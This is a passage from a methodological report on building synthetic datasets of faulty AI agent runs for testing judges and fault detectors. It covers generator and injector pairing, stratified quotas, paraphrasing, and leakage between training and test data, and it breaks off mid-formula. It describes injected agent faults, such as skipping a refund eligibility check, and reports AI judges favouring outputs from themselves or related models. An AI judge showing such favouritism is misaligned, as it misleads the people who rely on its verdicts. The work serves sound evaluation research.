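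*CORRECT* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite design, in which the model that wrote a run also inserts the error. Its dataset, CORRECT-Error, contains more than 2,000 failed runs of multi-agent systems.

Starting from a successful run, software finds the most similar failure in a small set that people have annotated, and a language model plans where a comparable error would fit. GPT-5, which wrote the successful run, then rewrites the message at that point. It is prompted to describe the agent's formatting style first, and to confirm at the end that the new message keeps this style and leads to a wrong answer. Yu and colleagues say that using the original model guarantees a consistent style.

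The model writes the error in a separate call, working from a plan and a checklist, so it may not write the way it did while solving the task.

In a test of realism, four experts spent 120 hours sorting an equal mix of synthetic and human-annotated failures. They mistook 47.1% of the synthetic runs for human-annotated ones and correctly identified 42.3% of the human-annotated runs, so they were right 47.6% of the time, slightly less than by guessing. But the paper also reports that 94.4% of the synthetic runs were judged genuine by at least two of five labellers, and 52.9% by all five. That would mean at least 69% of the individual verdicts on synthetic runs were "genuine", rather than 47.1%, so these figures cannot all describe the same judgements.

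Even a perfect result would be weak evidence about label cues, because the experts had to tell two collections of failures apart. A trained classifier might still find the rewritten message within a run.

When the same model writes the run and inserts the error, their effects on the results can't be separated. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, a Qwen-2.5-7B judge located the error to within one step in 34.8% of GPT-4o-mini's runs but only 14.7% of GPT-5-nano's. On maths problems, it did so in 10.2% of GPT-4o-mini's runs and 41.8% of GPT-5-nano's. The judge may have done worse on GPT-5-nano's HotpotQA runs because the runs were harder to follow or because the errors were harder to spot.

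Pinjari and Saint-Germain likewise defend AgentDrift's single generator by arguing that its style cannot separate the classes. They acknowledge in the DriftNet paper that using one generator may create a dependence on its style.

In a design between the two, each of several models writes its own clean runs and inserts its own faults into them, which corresponds to the diagonal of the grid. Each run has a single author, and every style occurs in both classes. In the earlier example, A's excess of 10 points applies to a quarter of the data, so the average excess is 2.5 points, the same as with the 12 mixed pairs. A has no part in three quarters of the data, compared with half under pairing.

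Much of the expected benefit of pairing therefore comes from using several models. Pairing adds to that only if using one model in both roles does extra harm, or if the builder wants to measure generator and injector effects separately. Until somebody has measured that harm, the diagonal design looks like the safer choice for training a detector, because it creates no author cue and needs no sham edits. The full grid is worth the extra work for studying how judges from different families respond to each other's runs and faults.

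### Pairing without a second writer

The injector does not have to write any of the trajectory. In *Aegis*, Kong and colleagues alter what an agent reads so that the agent makes the mistake itself. This method lets model B choose the fault and model A commit it in its own words. Model A still writes the faulty step under a special instruction, and traces of that instruction may show in its thoughts. The equivalent of a sham edit would be a harmless extra instruction at the same step of a clean run.

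A fault can also be inserted into an outline, before the trajectory is written. In *HINTBench*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) first have a model outline a safe run, including the tool order and the environment's responses, and write it out in full. For a faulty version, they change the outline at one to three points and have a model expand it into a complete trajectory. A builder could have model B alter the outline and model A write out both versions.

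As in StepShield, this approach produces trajectories without the identical openings that a good matched pair has. It also requires careful checking. Three annotators reviewed 1,147 candidate trajectories for *HINTBench* and unanimously accepted 685, or about 60%.

When a second model has to write the text, it can try to imitate the first. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes synthetic reasoning that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote to train a detector for another model, Qwen3.8-27B. One version of the prompt specifies a terse voice like the target model's and includes two excerpts of its real reasoning. The results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that imitation will disguise the second model's wording better than its behaviour, so it may be good enough for a single reworded thought but is unlikely to be enough for a continuation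 with twenty tool calls.

### The missing experiment

No published benchmark of agent runs appears to cross the models that write trajectories with the models that insert faults, and no published ablation isolates the effect of pairing. The closest precedents vary only the model that inserts the errors. *FRED* (2025), a project on hallucinations in financial text, used three models to insert errors, partly to reduce dependence on any one model's biases. In *Tricky²* (2026), GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model add bugs to human-written programs, using the same prompt. *Counsel* does cross two roles, but they are agent and judge.

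A proper test would cover all 16 pairings of trajectory writer and fault inserter, include sham edits, and score evaluators from inside and outside the pool. It would measure $D_m$, the difference in a judge's accuracy between same-model and different-model pairs. For a judge with 80% accuracy, detecting a 5-point difference would take about 2,700 faulty trajectories, spread evenly across the pairings.

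How $D_m$ varies across evaluators would help to explain its cause. If a change of author makes faults easier to detect, same-model pairs should be harder for every evaluator that notices the change, whether or not it is related to the pool. If having written both the trajectory and the fault helps a model as an evaluator, its same-model pairs should be easier, but only for that model and its relatives. The two effects could cancel out for a member of the pool, so evaluators from outside the pool are necessary.

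*Aegis* allows an easier first check because it randomly chooses whether the injector writes the faulty action or leaves it to the agent. If detectors do much better on the faults the injector wrote, the change of author is a likely reason, although the two methods may also produce different mistakes.

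## Sampling models by strata

Stratified model sampling fixes in advance how many trajectories each model contributes in each domain and fault type. Varying the pairs of generator and injector does not determine these numbers. Without a plan, they tend to follow price and convenience, so that the cheapest model writes most of the data or one model writes all the banking runs.

### Strata, quotas and weights

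A stratum is a subgroup whose members share certain features. In an agent dataset, one stratum might be model A's refund runs with a skipped check. A stratum's quota is the number of runs the builder plans for it. Four models, five domains and six fault types give 120 strata, so a quota of ten means 1,200 runs. Ten runs are too few to score a judge on a single stratum, because the margin of error is about 25 points. But each model has 300 runs, which is enough to score the judge on each model.

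Quotas by model alone are not enough. If models A and B write 600 runs each, but A writes all the runs with skipped checks and B all those with invented promises, a judge's lower score on B's runs could be due to the model or to the type of fault.

Equal allocation gives every model the same quota, while proportional allocation follows each model's share of some population, such as the agents a company uses. Equal quotas are better for comparing models, but *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on auditing model outputs, warns that they can oversample small strata and undersample the ones that contain most of the outputs. Weighting corrects for this afterwards by setting each stratum's share of the final score, however many runs it contains.

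Quotas also need a rule for strata with too few runs. *Harness-Bench* (2026) drew a sample from 6,864 agent runs to study errors. For each combination of a model and a harness (the software that connects the model to its tools), it planned to take 20 runs with full marks and 20 from each of three lower score bands. If a band had fewer than 20 runs, it took all of them and filled the remaining places from the band with the most runs left. It also recorded each run's inclusion probability (its chance of being selected). A run with a 10% chance stands for ten runs, so weighting each run by the inverse of its probability gives estimates for the whole collection.

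### How much the mix matters

*PADMÉ* contains 1,000 pairs of customer-service runs. For each task and criterion (friendliness, clarity or whether the agent solved the problem), GPT-OSS-120B writes instructions that steer an agent towards good, acceptable or bad behaviour. One agent model then carries out the task twice, each time with a different one of these instructions. An evaluator scores each run separately, and is correct if it gives the higher score to the run with the better instruction.

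The evaluators' accuracy depended on which of three small open models acted as the agent. The table shows the 25 evaluators' average accuracy and the accuracy of two individual evaluators. Each mix lists the shares of GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B and Nemotron Lightning 3.5, in that order.

| Evaluator | GPT-OSS-120B's runs | GPT-OSS-20B's runs | Nemotron's runs | Equal mix | 70/20/10 mix | 10/20/70 mix |
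|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 25 | 74.9% | 70.5% | 65.1% | 70.2% | 73.0% | 67.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75% | 71% | 59% | 68.3% | 72.6% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 63% | 68% | 67.0% | 68.4% | 67.2% |

The average moves by almost six points although no evaluator has changed. The ranking can also change, as Gemma is four points ahead of DeepSeek in one mix and four points behind in another. This pair is an extreme case, but a leaderboard that reports only the total would not show the reversal.

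### The stratified mean and its variance

The mixed scores in the table are stratified means. In the notation of Junker (2012), in *Stratified Sampling Examples*,

$$\bar{y}_{st} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_h\,\bar{y}_h, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}_{st}) \approx \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_h^2\,\frac{s_h^2}{n_h}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of strata, $n_h$ the number of runs in stratum $h$, $\bar{y}_h$ the evaluator's average score on those runs, $s_h^2$ the variance of its scores within the stratum, and $W_h$ the stratum's weight, where the weights add up to 1. For verdicts that are either right or wrong, $s_h^2$ is close to $\bar{y}_h(1-\bar{y}_h)$. The variances add because the builder samples each stratum independently.

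Junker's variance formula has an extra factor, $1 - n_h/N_h$, where $N_h$ is the size of the stratum in the population. Zuev (2013), in *Math 408, Lecture 19*, points out that this factor is close to 1 when the sample is a small part of the stratum. That is the case here, because a model can write as many trajectories as anyone wants. In an ordinary survey, $N_h$ also determines the weight $W_h$, which is the stratum's share of the population. Trajectories that a model could write have no natural population, so the builder has to choose the weights and say what they represent.

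The choice of quotas affects how precisely a dataset can answer different questions. For an evaluator with the average accuracies above and 1,000 independent verdicts, the standard errors are:

| Quotas | Score with equal weights | Score with 70/20/10 weights | Score on Nemotron's runs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 for each model | 1.4 points | 1.8 points | 2.6 points |
| 700, 200 and 100 | 2.0 points | 1.4 points | 4.8 points |

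Equal quotas are the safer choice for a public benchmark, because its users will want different weights and the loss of precision is small.

Stratifying does little for precision unless the strata differ widely. In Junker's example of three urns of coloured balls, stratifying barely reduced the variance when 10%, 20% and 30% of the balls were yellow, but cut it by almost 40% when the shares were 10%, 50% and 90%. The three accuracies in *PADMÉ* are much closer together, so stratifying by agent model would reduce the variance by less than 1%.

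Neyman allocation sets each quota in proportion to $W_h s_h$, which gives more runs to the strata where scores vary most. The builder doesn't know those variances before testing, and they differ between evaluators. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) estimates them with a small stand-in model. On exam questions, this cut the squared error to 84% of that of simple random sampling, compared with about 91% for equal and proportional quotas. With the accuracies in *PADMÉ* and equal weights, Neyman allocation would give quotas of about 317, 334 and 349. These are so close to equal that the method is hardly worth using when the reason to stratify by model is to control the mix of models.

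### Random assignment within strata

Quotas set how many tasks each model gets, but not which ones. In *PADMÉ*, a fixed rule assigned each combination of task and criterion to an agent model. All three agent models were also among the evaluators, and the fixed rule made it impossible to tell whether they had an advantage on their own runs.

GPT-OSS-120B was 9.1 points more accurate on its own runs than on the others, while GPT-OSS-20B was 0.6 points less accurate and Nemotron 15.7 points less. Subtracting the corresponding average gap for the 22 evaluators that wrote no runs leaves about +2, −1 and −8 points. Even the largest of these, Nemotron's −8, is hard to interpret, because hard runs may affect weak and strong evaluators differently, and the average of all 22 may therefore be a poor reference for a weak evaluator like Nemotron. Two evaluators come close to Nemotron's overall accuracy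 of 62%. Compared with Mistral Large 2, which was 18 points less accurate on Nemotron's runs than on the rest, Nemotron would have an advantage of about 2 points on its own runs. Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was slightly more accurate on them, it would have a disadvantage of about 17.

Some of this disagreement may come from the tasks. Suppose the fixed rule gave Nemotron many flight cancellations, and Mistral is bad at judging those. Mistral would then score low on Nemotron's runs even if another model had written them. Subtracting the reference scores removes only the difficulty that all evaluators share, so it cannot correct for a weakness specific to Mistral.

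Assigning tasks at random within each stratum fixes this problem. With twelve refund tasks and three models, the builder shuffles the tasks and gives four to each model. Any remaining difference between the models' tasks is then due to chance, and the margin of error accounts for it. *Randomized block designs*, a chapter in the statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, gives the general rule: "Block what you can, randomize what you cannot." Blocking means keeping a known source of variation constant within each group, as the strata do for domain and fault type.

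One model's runs can be harder to judge than another's even under random assignment. If Nemotron responds weakly to its instructions, its good and bad runs will look alike on any task, so estimating its advantage still requires reference evaluators.

### Several models on the same task

Having several models attempt the same task removes the differences between tasks. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses this to test whether judges favour their own answers. On each question, it compares a judge's preference for its own wrong answer with its preference for a wrong answer by another model of similar ability. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses several models per task, for its 42 tasks with files and databases. The benchmark tests judges that can use tools to inspect the environment after an agent has finished. Its 155 tasks and 516 trajectories also cover web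 searches and office programs. The faults are mistakes the agents made themselves, and people checked the labels.

For the file and database tasks, Shi and colleagues took runs by different models, put them into one format and kept up to three successful and three failed runs per task. The common format removes differences in layout but not in how the models act.

In the office tasks, successful runs tend to be shorter than failed ones, so a judge could do well just by counting steps. Shi and colleagues therefore chose long successes and short failures. This separates success from length but could link success to the model instead. The names of the source files suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 had a limit of 15 steps and Qwen2.5-VL a limit of 100. If so, short failures are easiest to find among Claude's runs, and only models with a higher limit can supply very long successes. A quota for successes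 and failures from each model would prevent this.

Choosing runs by hand also makes the set less representative. Long successes are unusual, so a judge's accuracy on a set full of them doesn't measure how often it would be right in ordinary use. Where enough runs are available, a random draw within bands of similar length would remove the link between length and success just as well, and the inclusion probabilities would make it possible to correct the accuracy estimate.

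### How rejection changes the quotas

A validator usually accepts some models' runs more often than others', so each model's share of the finished dataset can differ from the plan. If three models write 100 runs each and the validator accepts 90, 60 and 30, the planned equal shares become 50%, 33% and 17%. A single stratum can also lose most of its runs, as in AgentDrift, where the format check rejected nine out of ten full hijacks in banking.

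*PADMÉ* shows a milder case. Two filter models compared the runs in each pair, and a pair survived only if both picked the run with the better instruction. A rejected pair got up to two more attempts. Of the 375 pairs planned for each criterion, 355 survived for friendliness, 329 for solving the problem and 316 for clarity. Evaluators are also most accurate on friendliness, averaging 79.5% against 62.0% for clarity, so the filter made the test slightly easier. If the criteria had equal shares of the test, average accuracy would be 69.8% instead of 70.1%.

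The retries kept this effect small, but refilling a quota doesn't undo the selection. The stratum reaches its planned size with runs that passed the validator, and the kinds of run it often rejects stay rare.

The selection can also favour a particular model. The second filter in *PADMÉ* was GPT-OSS-120B, which had also written a third of the runs and all the steering instructions. Six people checked a sample of 150 pairs. Of the sampled pairs that reached the second filter, it rejected none of the 42 written by GPT-OSS-120B and 10 of the 72 written by the other two models. In 8 of those 10 cases, most of the people who checked the pair agreed with its label, so the rejection was probably a mistake. If the filter had been equally likely to reject every pair, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B's pairs may just show a clearer contrast, since the evaluators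 on average also do best on them. Either way, the filter increased GPT-OSS-120B's share of the runs.

Filtering can still be worthwhile. The first filter, Nemotron, raised agreement between the labels and the human majority from 73.3% to 84.2%, and the second added only 0.4 points.

Builders should therefore publish the number of planned, attempted and accepted runs for each stratum. Users can combine the accepted counts with the scores per stratum to apply their own weights, and can compare attempted with accepted runs to see where the validator rejected the largest share. *PADMÉ* gives these counts for each agent model, domain, criterion and contrast, but not for their combinations. Builders need the combined counts to see, for example, that one model's clarity runs almost never pass.

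### Which models count as separate

Equal quotas for four models do little to balance a sample if three of the models are closely related. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favour models trained on the output of a model related to the judge, and measured how much the kind of relationship matters.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. Two students then answered the questions of two public benchmarks, and the models that had taught them judged which answers were better. Let $w_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that student $i$ wins when teacher $j$ is the judge. For students 1 and 2, the leakage score simplifies to

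$$L = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{11}-w_{12}}{w_{11}+w_{12}} + \frac{w_{22}-w_{21}}{w_{22}+w_{21}}\right).$$

If each student wins 62% of the time when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does, $L$ is 24%. An $L$ of zero means that, on average, the teachers did not favour their own students.

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, using GPT-4o and Gemini.

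| Relationship | How they tested it | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | The judge wrote the training data | 23.6% |
| Inheritance | A model trained on the judge's output wrote the data | 19.3% with the same prompts, 22.3% with new ones |
| Same family, same series | For example, GPT-4o wrote the data and GPT-4 Turbo judged | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | For example, GPT-4o wrote the data and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged | 2.8% |

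Judges favoured students trained on data from a model that had itself been trained on the judge's output almost as much as students trained directly on the judge's output. A shared company name is a poorer guide to this bias, since judges hardly favoured the students of models from a different series in the same family.

These figures come from one type of student and one pair of teachers. With GPT-4o and Llama as the teachers instead, there was almost no leakage even when each judge had written the data itself. The study measures which answers a judge prefers, so it doesn't directly test how judges find faults in agent runs. Still, as a working rule, a builder could count a model and its fine-tuned or distilled descendants as one family, and set quotas by family before dividing each family's quota among its models.

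The effective number of families measures how varied a pool is. It equals $1/\sum_f p_f^2$, where $p_f$ is the share of runs from family $f$. Equal quotas for GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna and Claude Opus 5 give the two families shares of 75% and 25%, so the effective number is only 1.6.

Builders cannot always tell which models are related, because developers seldom disclose whose output they trained on. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers either. But a small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain identifying traces. Many of these were superficial, since the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.8% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their formatting habits. Putting all runs into one format, as in *AJ-Bench*, may therefore weaken the effect of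 unknown relationships.

### Models outside the pool

Reweighting the runs cannot represent a model that wrote none of them. Suppose an evaluator scores 70% on the pool, but 30% of a company's runs come from a model outside it. Without further assumptions, the evaluator's accuracy on the company's runs could be anywhere between 49% and 79%.

The variance formula doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of models. For an evaluator with the average accuracies in *PADMÉ*, 1,000 pairs give a margin of error of about 3 points, but only for those three agent models. If they were a random draw from a wider population of models, the margin for that population would be about 12 points, because there are only three averages and they differ so much. More runs per model would hardly reduce the 12-point margin. Real pools are not random draws. All three agents in *PADMÉ* use at most 5.1 billion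 parameters at a time, so they are a poor guide to runs by much larger models.

Models released later are a particular problem for trained judges. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers by the same model. The training answers came from weaker, mostly older models such as Gemma 2 and Qwen2, and the test answers from stronger ones such as Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. On maths problems, every combination of judge model and training method was less accurate on the stronger models' answers. Retraining on those answers improved the judges, so stronger models' mistakes being harder to spot may explain part of the lower accuracy but can't explain all of it.

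A builder can add a stratum for each important new model and keep the old ones, so that earlier scores remain comparable. Quotas still cannot average out errors that every model in the pool makes (see "Biases that a change of model does not remove").

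## Paraphrasing the prompts that produce the data

Quotas determine which model writes each trajectory, but a thousand runs by four models can still come from a single prompt. If that prompt contains one worked example, every model may copy it, as AgentDrift's generator did with its $5,000 transfers. Rewording the prompts takes little effort and reduces such repetition, but it changes the wording of the runs far more than the agents' behaviour.

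### What a builder can reword

| What the builder rewords | What this can reduce | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction to the generator | Phrases, names and amounts copied from one prompt | The generator's own style and its usual order of steps |
| The instruction to the injector | Stock phrases at the faulty step | The kind of fault |
| The finished text | Recurring phrases from any source, and part of the writer's style | Everything the agent does |

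A reworded generator prompt also needs a new worked example, because the model can copy names and amounts from the old example even if the rest of the prompt has changed.

Rewording the finished text does little to hide which model wrote it. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models had written an answer. It was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. After GPT-4o mini had paraphrased every answer, a retrained classifier still reached 91.4%. Only summarising the answers lowered accuracy substantially, to 58.1%. Changing the instructions to the writing models also had little effect. In a test with four smaller models, asking for a single paragraph of at most 100 words reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 93.0%.

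Paraphrasing can make a test fairer even if the model that wrote it remains recognisable. In the preference leakage experiments, rewriting the answers to remove formatting habits cut the judges' favouritism almost in half. But Yuan and colleagues measured three causes of generator advantage and found that language style was the smallest, so even perfect paraphrasing would probably leave most of that advantage.

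### One fault in four wordings

Suppose the injector receives the clean kettle run and one of these instructions.

| Instruction to the injector | Tool calls in the resulting run |
|---|---|
| **Original:** Have the agent issue the refund without calling check_eligibility. | get_customer, lookup_order, get_policy, issue_refund, reply |
| **Paraphrase 1:** Delete the eligibility check, so that the agent goes straight from the policy to the payment. | The same |
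| **Paraphrase 2:** The agent should pay the refund. At no point in the run does it use check_eligibility. | The same |
| **Paraphrase 3:** Leave out check_eligibility. The payment and the reply to the customer still happen. | The same |
| **Changed specification:** Have check_eligibility report that the shop has already refunded this order, and have the agent pay anyway. | get_customer, lookup_order, get_policy, check_eligibility, issue_refund, reply |

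The first four instructions might produce different thoughts at step 4, such as "Policy covers this, paying now" or "The kettle is inside the window, so the refund can go out". This makes it harder for a detector to rely on a stock phrase. But the fault is the same each time, and a judge can find it by noticing the missing call.

With the changed specification, the agent makes the call but ignores the result. A judge that only checks for the call would catch the first four faults and miss this one. A dataset produced from a hundred wordings of the original instruction would never reveal the judge's weakness.

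### Measuring variety

The simplest measure of textual variety is word-sequence overlap, the share of one text's $n$-word sequences that also occur in another. If $G_n(a)$ is the set of such sequences in text $a$, then

$$O_n(a,b) = \frac{|G_n(a) \cap G_n(b)|}{|G_n(a)|}.$$

*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* applies a filter of this kind to its synthetic reasoning. Copying was a risk because many of the prompts contained excerpts of real reasoning. The filter rejects any trajectory with an overlap above 0.30 in eight-word sequences with a real trajectory or another synthetic one. By the formula above, a 300-word text has up to 293 such sequences and would fail if more than 87 of them appeared in another text. The 1,287 accepted trajectories overlap with the real ones by at most 0.207, with a median of 0.022.

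A filter that measures overlap in eight-word sequences catches copying but not paraphrasing. Changing every eighth word breaks every such sequence, so the overlap can fall to zero while the content stays the same.

Embeddings are better at finding paraphrases. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The usual distance between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is

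$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

But this distance can also be small between "I checked eligibility and then paid" and "I paid without checking eligibility", because both sentences are about the same subject.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee et al., 2025) found that standard similarity measures often disagreed with people about whether two answers were really different. It therefore counted answers as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one answer. For a test of judges, a similar rule would count two runs as different only if a judge could plausibly get one right and the other wrong.

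Counting distinct tool sequences measures behaviour more directly. In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of 48,000 trajectories from the same model. The set in which the agent had only a search tool and a browsing tool contained 1,231 distinct sequences. The set that drew on 373 tools contained 25,084, even though its runs were shorter on average. Much of this difference comes from the tools and tasks, which rewording a prompt would not add.

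A simple count ignores how often each sequence occurs. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) suggests measuring the entropy of complete paths instead. With $p_i$ as the share of runs that follow sequence $i$, the standard formula is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Two sets of 1,000 refund runs can each contain ten different sequences but differ in entropy. The entropy is 3.3 bits if each sequence occurs 100 times, but only 0.1 bits if one occurs 991 times and the others once each.

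Both measures would miss the changed specification in the table, because its tool calls are the same as in the clean run. To tell the two apart, a builder has to include important results in the sequence, for example by recording "check_eligibility: already refunded" as a separate kind of step.

### How much variety paraphrasing adds

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues also tested whether paraphrasing a prompt makes a model's answers more varied. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro answered 100 open-ended prompts eight times each. Using a new paraphrase for every answer made the answers only marginally more varied than repeating the same prompt. Showing the model its earlier answers and asking for a different one worked much better, and made the answers about as varied as those of eight people. Newer models may respond differently.

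An injector could likewise receive the faulty steps it has already written and a request for something new, but it would then have to write its runs one after another, with a longer prompt each time. Asking for several items at once is simpler. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) reports that this consistently increased variety. Repeatedly revising the prompt for diversity improved a measure of phrase variety by 10% to 19%, but the effect on the data's usefulness depended on the task.

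*Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues, 2026) tested paraphrasing the finished text of tool-calling data. For each user request, a model wrote four versions that required the same tool call, and the researchers kept one at random. This made one existing dataset, ToolAce, slightly more varied but left another, APIGen, unchanged or slightly worse.

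Their own method chooses the tool call first and then writes a request to match. In each round, a model takes earlier requests as input and generates new ones, and a program keeps those that add the most variety. On a measure of variety in sentence structure, the resulting data scored 23.4, compared with 21.3 for the paraphrased ToolAce and 20.0 for APIGen.

Greenstein and colleagues consider variety in the values of a tool call separately. Models tend to produce common values, such as Apple's stock symbol or US dollars. In one comparison, repeatedly prompting a model for a value gave an average entropy of 1.85 bits across 20 answers, equivalent to fewer than four equally common values. Their method reached 4.32 bits, the maximum for 20 answers, but it was designed to increase this measure. Its lead over the existing datasets was smaller on a measure it was not designed to increase. In the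 refund example, varying the values would mean changing the product, price and delivery date. These changes can matter to a judge if some orders fall close to the 30-day limit.

Rewriting varied material can preserve its variety. In *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), a model rewrote real online posts to remove toxic content. The rewritten posts were slightly more diverse than the originals and much more diverse than conversations the model had made up. A builder with a few hundred real runs may therefore get more variety by rewriting them than by paraphrasing a prompt.

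Adding paraphrases to a dataset can also make it larger without making it much more informative. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) even uses them to lower diversity on purpose, by replacing some of the items with paraphrases of others. If a dataset has $n$ runs in families of $m$ paraphrases, and a judge's results on two members of a family have a correlation of $\rho$, its effective size is about

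$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, a thousand runs made from 100 originals are worth about 182 independent ones.

### Effects on rankings

Rewording can also change which model comes out ahead. According to *Brittlebench* (2026), a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. The changes included rewording and adding quotation marks or line breaks. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing questions lowered most models' scores but largely preserved their ranking. Both results can be true, because swapping two adjacent models alters a ranking of six but leaves 14 of the 15 pairs in the same order.

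The wording of a judge's instructions matters too, at least for some tasks. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rewording them changed models' positions in 43.3% of comparisons on SQuAD v2, a question-answering test, and in none on MTBench, a test of dialogue. On SQuAD v2, GPT-4o ranged from first to third place. In *reWordBench* (2025), paraphrasing the text to be judged also made reward models, which score answers during training, less accurate at ranking answers.

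None of these experiments rewords the prompts that produce trajectories. Rewording an injector's instruction could make its faults subtler or more obvious, which might change how the judges rank, but the size of this effect is unknown. Builders could measure it by assigning several wordings at random within each stratum and recording which one produced each run. A few wordings may be enough. *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning about tables, found that rankings based on one prompt format were unreliable, and that consistency improved most between about two and eight formats.

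### New style and altered meaning

A paraphrasing model adds its own style. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) used classifiers that predict an author's traits from a text. After a language model rewrote the texts, the classifiers more often predicted older authors and authors with stronger moral concerns. The effect on age was large. Paraphrasing a whole dataset with one model may similarly make the runs of different generators more alike and give an advantage to evaluators related to that model. As with sham edits, the clean runs need the same rewriting as the faulty ones.

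Paraphrasing can also change the meaning. "Have the agent pay before it checks eligibility" looks like another version of the original instruction, but it allows the agent to check eligibility after paying. If the agent does so, the label "skipped check" would be wrong. *AlienBench* (2026), which asks models to describe alien creatures, contains a milder example. One of its five rewordings says that the creature "evolved" on its planet, while others say only that it lives there. The word "evolved" could push answers towards biology.

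A second model can check for such changes. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote paraphrases that had to be true under the same conditions as the original sentence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro audited them, and a program checked their length and removed duplicates. However, models from the same family may misread a sentence in the same way.

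A program can detect a skipped check by confirming that check_eligibility is missing from the finished run. It can't detect an invented promise this way, so a person or a model has to read the reply. When paraphrasing finished runs, a builder can lock the tool calls, results and amounts and let the model change only the thoughts and the reply. Even then, the model can turn an oversight into a deliberate violation by changing "It is inside the 30 days, so I can refund it" to "I'll skip the eligibility check to save time".

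### Paraphrases on both sides of a split

Paraphrase leakage occurs when versions of the same item end up in both the training and the test data. A detector can then recognise the item instead of the fault. Random splitting makes leakage almost certain. If each item has four versions and 80% of all versions go into training, a version in the test set has at least one other version of the same item in training about 99% of the time ($1 - 0.2^3$).

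In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), training on items that meant the same as test items raised accuracy on MuSR, a reasoning test, by up to 22 points. Accuracy on a control benchmark did not rise, so the models had not become better at reasoning in general. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), a study of sorting purchases into categories, having exact duplicates on both sides of the split between training and test data overstated the accuracy of trained word-based classifiers by 0.8 to 8.6 points.

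Similarity filters catch only some of these cases. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) removes documents whose word-frequency similarity to a document on the other side of the split is above 0.95. A thorough paraphrase would pass that test, so the project also uses embeddings to search for close neighbours.

A builder who made the paraphrases can avoid the problem by labeling each version with its original's identifier and keeping all versions of a prompt on the same side of the train-test split. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) made this correction after finding that near-identical responses in both training and test data had inflated its results.

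Models also write paraphrases that nobody asked for, and these have no shared identifier. The representational-effective-theory project had a model write 9,505 questions with false premises for a separate dataset. The project removed 264 exact duplicates, then grouped the rest by a "family key", which replaces synonyms, drops common words and negations, and sorts the remaining words. Keeping one question per family removed another 996. Within each family, the program separated claims from their negations before choosing which to keep. A similar key for refund runs would need the same precaution, or it would treat "paid after checking" and "paid without checking" as the same behaviour.

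A detector may learn the phrases that a particular injector instruction tends to produce. Keeping families together does not reveal this, because the same instruction can produce runs in many families. A builder can test for it by holding out one wording of the instruction, as in a generator-held-out split, and comparing the detector's accuracy on the same new tasks under that wording and a familiar one. As with generators, lower accuracy under the held-out wording may also mean that it produces harder faults.

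## Biases that a change of model does not remove

Pairing, quotas and paraphrasing add variety, so they can only reduce biases that differ between models. If every model in the pool has the same tendency, or the builder gives every model the same list of faults, adding more models will reproduce the bias.

This matters most in *synthetic-to-synthetic evaluation*, where a method is built, tuned or validated on model-made data and then tested on model-made data. DriftNet is a clear case, because one model wrote both its training runs and its test runs. Having a different model write the test runs would be an improvement, but the evaluation would still be synthetic-to-synthetic.

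### Averaging over models

Language models learn from much of the same text by similar methods, so they make many of the same mistakes. Mixing models averages out only the mistakes on which they differ, and the shared ones stay in the test data. A method built on model-made data may have learned the same mistakes, and its score then rises because it shares them, not because it works better.

The size of the problem depends on how much the models have in common. Suppose a judge's score on runs by model $i$ differs by $b_i$ points from the score it would get on real runs. Part of this bias, $c$, is common to all the models, and the rest, $u_i$, is peculiar to model $i$. If each bias has variance $s^2$ and any two have correlation $r$, then $c$ has variance $rs^2$ and each $u_i$ has variance $(1-r)s^2$. The average bias over $M$ models is $c$ plus the average of the $u_i$, so its variance is

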